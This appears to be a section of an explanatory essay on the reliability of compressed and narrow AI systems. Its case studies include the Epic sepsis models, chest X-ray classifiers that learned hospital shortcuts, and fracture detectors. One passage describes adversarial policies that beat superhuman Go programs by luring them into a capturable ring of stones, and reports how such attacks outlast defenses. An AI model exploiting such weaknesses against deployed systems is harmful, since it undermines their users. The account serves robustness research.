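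Fine-tuning can also make a large model less accurate on unfamiliar data. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied models that grade other models' answers. Its results suggest that a large model works better without fine-tuning when the only examples available come from a different kind of text. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters made it slightly better at grading qualities such as readability, but generally worse at grading others, including factual accuracy. A specialized model's difficulty with unfamiliar data therefore comes partly from its training, not only from its size.

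A specialist may also remain confident on data unlike its training data, even when it performs poorly. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa to distinguish human from machine writing. It matched or beat purpose-built detectors on the kinds of text it had trained on. The researchers then trained it on nine kinds of text and tested it on a tenth, repeating this for each of the ten. It performed well below its usual level every time, yet it was at least 95% confident in 99.4% of its answers. A system that sends only low-confidence cases to a person would have missed nearly all of these mistakes.

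### What a compressed model loses first

Many small models in use started out as large ones. Developers can distil a large model into a small one, as described earlier, or shrink it directly in two main ways:

- Pruning sets many of the parameters to zero, usually those closest to zero already.
- Quantization keeps all the parameters but stores each one less precisely. With 4 bits per parameter instead of 16, each can take only 16 different values, and a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 gigabytes of memory instead of 16.

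Compressed models often score almost as well as the originals on average, but their extra mistakes are spread unevenly. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Sara Hooker and colleagues trained many copies of an image classifier with and without pruning, and looked for images that the two groups usually labelled differently. The few they found tended to be unusual, unclear or from rare categories. People also found many of them hard to label.

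An average can miss this. Suppose a test has 9,500 common images and 500 rare ones, and a model gets 90% of the common images and 60% of the rare ones right. If pruning lowers only the second figure, to 40%, overall accuracy falls by just one point, from 88.5% to 87.5%, although the model now fails on a third of the rare images it used to get right. These numbers are invented, but Hooker and colleagues describe the same pattern.

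In a 2020 follow-up study, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker and colleagues pruned networks that judged hair color from photographs of celebrities. Errors rose most for groups of people with few examples in the training data. The same collection contains very few blond men, so a network can learn to treat being a man as evidence against being blond. Li and colleagues therefore use it as another test of shortcuts. If a network has memorized exceptions to the shortcut, pruning may erase them but leave the shortcut intact.

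Distillation can have a similar effect. In *Teacher's Pet* (2021), Michal Lukasik and colleagues found that it could improve a small model's average accuracy while making it worse on categories with few examples, because the small model copied and amplified the large one's mistakes. But distillation can also give a small model some of the breadth it would otherwise lack. Strands Decider and Qwen3.5-2B have the same starting point and number of parameters, but Strands Decider learned partly by imitating a model twice its size. It scored almost 10 points higher than Qwen3.5-2B on Piccolo and colleagues' emotion datasets.

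*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that changing a network's parameters in larger steps during training makes it less dependent on shortcuts and easier to compress. For a model that is already trained, Hooker and colleagues suggest running the original and compressed versions on the same inputs and having a person examine the cases where their outputs differ.

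## Narrow systems in use

A developer can restrict a system to one task whatever its number of parameters. The restriction can make the system safer to rely on in four ways:

- **Few possible outputs.** A model that only scores patients' risk of an infection from 0 to 100 can't write malicious code.
- **Inputs that someone can specify and monitor.** Software can withhold a score when a patient's record lacks a necessary blood test.
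- **A clear test for error.** A hospital can compare each risk score with what later happened to the patient.
- **Limited harm.** A wrong score may cost a patient timely treatment, but the model can't take any other action.

The third benefit is that a buyer can estimate a system's error rate. Suppose an inspector tests a system on 300 randomly chosen cases and finds no errors. A system that was wrong on 1% of such cases would pass this test only about 5% of the time, so the tested system's error rate is probably below 1%. This estimate depends on two conditions, both of which have failed in practice: the system must be used on cases like the ones tested, and the inspector's definition of an error must match what the user cares about.

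### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US company that sells software for hospital records, released a model to predict sepsis. The model was a logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a risk score, so it was small and simple in form as well as narrow. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

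*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients in the University of Michigan's hospital system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model gave no alert in 1,709 of those, or 67%. It gave alerts in 18% of all stays, but only about one in eight of the stays with alerts involved sepsis. Its AUROC, which measures how well it separated stays with sepsis from those without, was 63%, where 50% is chance. Epic had reported 76% to 83%.

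In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing records, which hospitals fill in differently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would notice, and when. Singh thinks Epic's definition of sepsis wasn't the one that matters to patients, but he doesn't think its analysis was wrong.

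The model's inputs also included antibiotics, which doctors often order because they already suspect sepsis. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much this affected the model's accuracy in 77,582 stays at the same hospital system. They calculated accuracy three times, each time leaving out more of the model's later predictions.

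| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 87% | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign that doctors were treating sepsis | 47% | 20% | 5% |

The model did slightly worse than chance in the last row, where a warning would be most useful. Some of the drop may reflect how little data a hospital has early in a stay. But the model also seems to have used the doctors' own suspicions as a shortcut, and its simple form didn't prevent this. Anyone who could read the list of inputs might have questioned the inclusion of antibiotics, but the model was proprietary. As with COMPAS, secrecy removed much of the benefit of a readable form.

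Results from one hospital show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that independent tests of the first Epic model produced AUROCs from 47% to 83%. Kamran and colleagues' table suggests that part of this range comes from how researchers chose which predictions to count.

### A second version with tighter limits

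Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many decision trees, so it is harder to interpret than the first. Hospitals can fine-tune it on data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it first.

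The table shows each system's results at an alert threshold low enough to catch 60% of the sepsis cases the study counted.

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold (0 to 100) | Patients flagged who had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of a usable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 82% | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 85% | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 90% | 37 | 25% | 10% |
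| MetroHealth | 92% | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. The old one's AUROC ranged from 65% to 84% across the sites. The new version still had an AUROC of 80% to 90% when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The comparison shows that the less readable model can be more dependable for one narrow task, but it can't show which change helped most, because the design, training and local fine-tuning all differed.

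The hospitals also had to limit how they used it. A threshold of 37 suited Emory, but at Michigan it would have missed many more cases. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient has no blood count yet, because those scores vary too much. At Michigan, this restriction left 30% of patients with sepsis without a usable score before they met the criteria for sepsis. Restricting how a system is used can therefore raise its measured accuracy partly by excluding cases, which the hospital then needs another way to catch.

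False alarms remain a problem. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that would begin in the next 12 hours. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, which reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate. The alerts may have prompted some of the tests and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look better than it is. However, the rate of sepsis didn't change after the hospitals introduced the model. The study did not measure whether the model saved lives.

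According to Epic, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 organizations still used the first.

### X-ray classifiers that recognized the hospital

A chest X-ray classifier has a narrow task, but its inputs are harder to specify than a blood count. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks with about 7 million parameters to find signs of pneumonia. They used 158,323 X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

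A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUROC of 93.1% on new images from those two places, but only 81.5% on images from Indiana. The first figure was misleading because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH ones. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH one, without looking at the lungs, would give an AUROC of 86.1% on the combined test. When the researchers tested the same network on Mount Sinai and NIH images separately, it scored 80.5% and 73.3%.

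This shortcut was easy to learn from the images. The researchers trained another network to identify where an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right. Covering the markers wouldn't have solved the problem, because most other regions of the image also indicated the hospital.

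To test whether the shortcut caused the poor results elsewhere, Zech and colleagues built training sets with equal numbers of images from each hospital. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% and changed only the share of cases from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and the NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 73.9% | 73.2% |
| 9% and 1% | 86.0% | 65.0% |
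| 9.9% and 0.1% | 89.9% | 64.1% |

The more strongly an X-ray's hospital of origin predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did at the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the pattern fits the explanation.

A classifier used at only one hospital can still rely on shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used different makes of portable X-ray scanner, and a network could distinguish perfectly between images from the two. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a classifier could use differences between the scanners to help predict it.

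Simpler models don't avoid the problem either. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained classifiers in the same way as several published systems for detecting COVID-19. The classifiers lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. They also tried two simpler models, the older image network AlexNet and a logistic regression that used features from a network trained on ordinary photographs, but neither generalized better. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because AlexNet has fewer layers than their main network but more parameters.

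DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing at a new hospital can fail to reveal a shortcut. Their networks used how patients were positioned, which differed between people with and without COVID-19 in both of their datasets. Such a shortcut can raise the score at the new hospital too.

### Go programs that lost to weak opponents

Go should be one of the easiest settings for building a robust system. The best programs are far stronger than any human. An opponent can only place a stone or pass, and the rules determine the winner. Programs also train by playing against themselves, so they face an opponent throughout training.

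Even so, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that beat KataGo, the strongest public Go program, in more than 97% of games. KataGo was playing at a superhuman level, but even amateurs could beat its opponent. The opponent won against KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a threat KataGo failed to detect. Human experts learned the strategy and, without a computer's help, used it to beat several top programs.

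Go is a narrow task, but it has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. A program can therefore be superhuman in the positions that usually arise and still play badly in others.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses. The first was already in place, as KataGo's developer had added positions from known attacks to its training. For the second, the researchers put a version of KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and the program learned to resist it. For the third, they built a new Go program from a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type of network. They then trained new attackers against each program. In the table, a program with more search steps examines more possible continuations before it moves.

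| Defense | Search steps per move | Games won by a new opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known attacks, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Training on known attacks, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Attacks still beat every defense, although the defenses made attacking harder. The opponent that won 81% of games against the nine-round program won only 4% when the program used 4,096 search steps, but a different opponent won 42% at the highest setting. The first opponent used less than 5% as much computing power as the program it beat.

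Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring. People find the variations equally easy to defend against, but the programs had to learn each one separately. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, so training a program against enough of them might eventually make it safe. The programs' narrowness limits the harm, since a failure only loses a game of Go, but it hasn't made them robust.

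### Fracture detectors alongside radiologists

Reviews of many products are a better guide to how often narrow systems fail than well-known failures are, because researchers have more reason to write up a surprising failure than a system that works as expected. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* reports that commercial programs for finding broken bones on X-rays detected 87% to 92% of fractures and correctly cleared 83% to 89% of images without one. In one sample of emergency patients, a program found 87.5% of fractures, the same share as the emergency physicians.

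The programs were less reliable just outside that task. In the same emergency sample, the figure was 60% for dislocated joints and 25% for fluid in a joint. A user who has seen a program find fractures well might assume that an X-ray it clears is normal, even though its record is reliable only for fractures.

Results were best when a radiologist stayed involved. In a study of routine use at several centers, two programs working alone were right about 92% to 93% of the time, while radiologists who used AI were right 97.6% of the time. The radiologist can look for what the program wasn't built to find, so the program's gaps do less harm. This arrangement suits a narrow system because the hospital can say in advance which findings the program covers and which are left to the radiologist.

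### Specialized and general systems on the same job

Medicine also provides some recent evidence on whether a specialized system beats a general model at real work, though the results conflict. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), practicing US physicians compared answers to questions that had come up in patient care, without knowing which system wrote them. They rated OE, a specialized clinical tool, above the general models GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on accuracy, usefulness, completeness, sourcing and ease of verification.

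The study acknowledges that other researchers recently found the reverse, with general systems outperforming specialized ones, including OE, on several clinical measures. It suggests that clinicians may use different tools for different purposes, so which system does better could depend on the questions a study collects. The results also depend on who grades the answers. When general models did the grading, their rankings often differed from the physicians', and the models were overconfident in those rankings.

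Even a clear win for OE would be weak evidence about parameter count, because a company can build a specialized tool around a large model. The ratings also measure answer quality, not patient outcomes. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) reports that there is still no conclusive evidence that specialized medical language models consistently beat general ones in everyday practice.

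For medical images, whether a specialized or a general model works better may depend on how common the type of image is. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that specialized models had difficulty with rare types, for which general models were a workable alternative. It also suggests that large general models trained to reason may be a better basis for clinical agents than small medical ones. These were benchmark tests, so a hospital would still need to compare the systems on its own patients. The four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study did this with the two sepsis models by letting the old one keep scoring patients while only the new one sent alerts.
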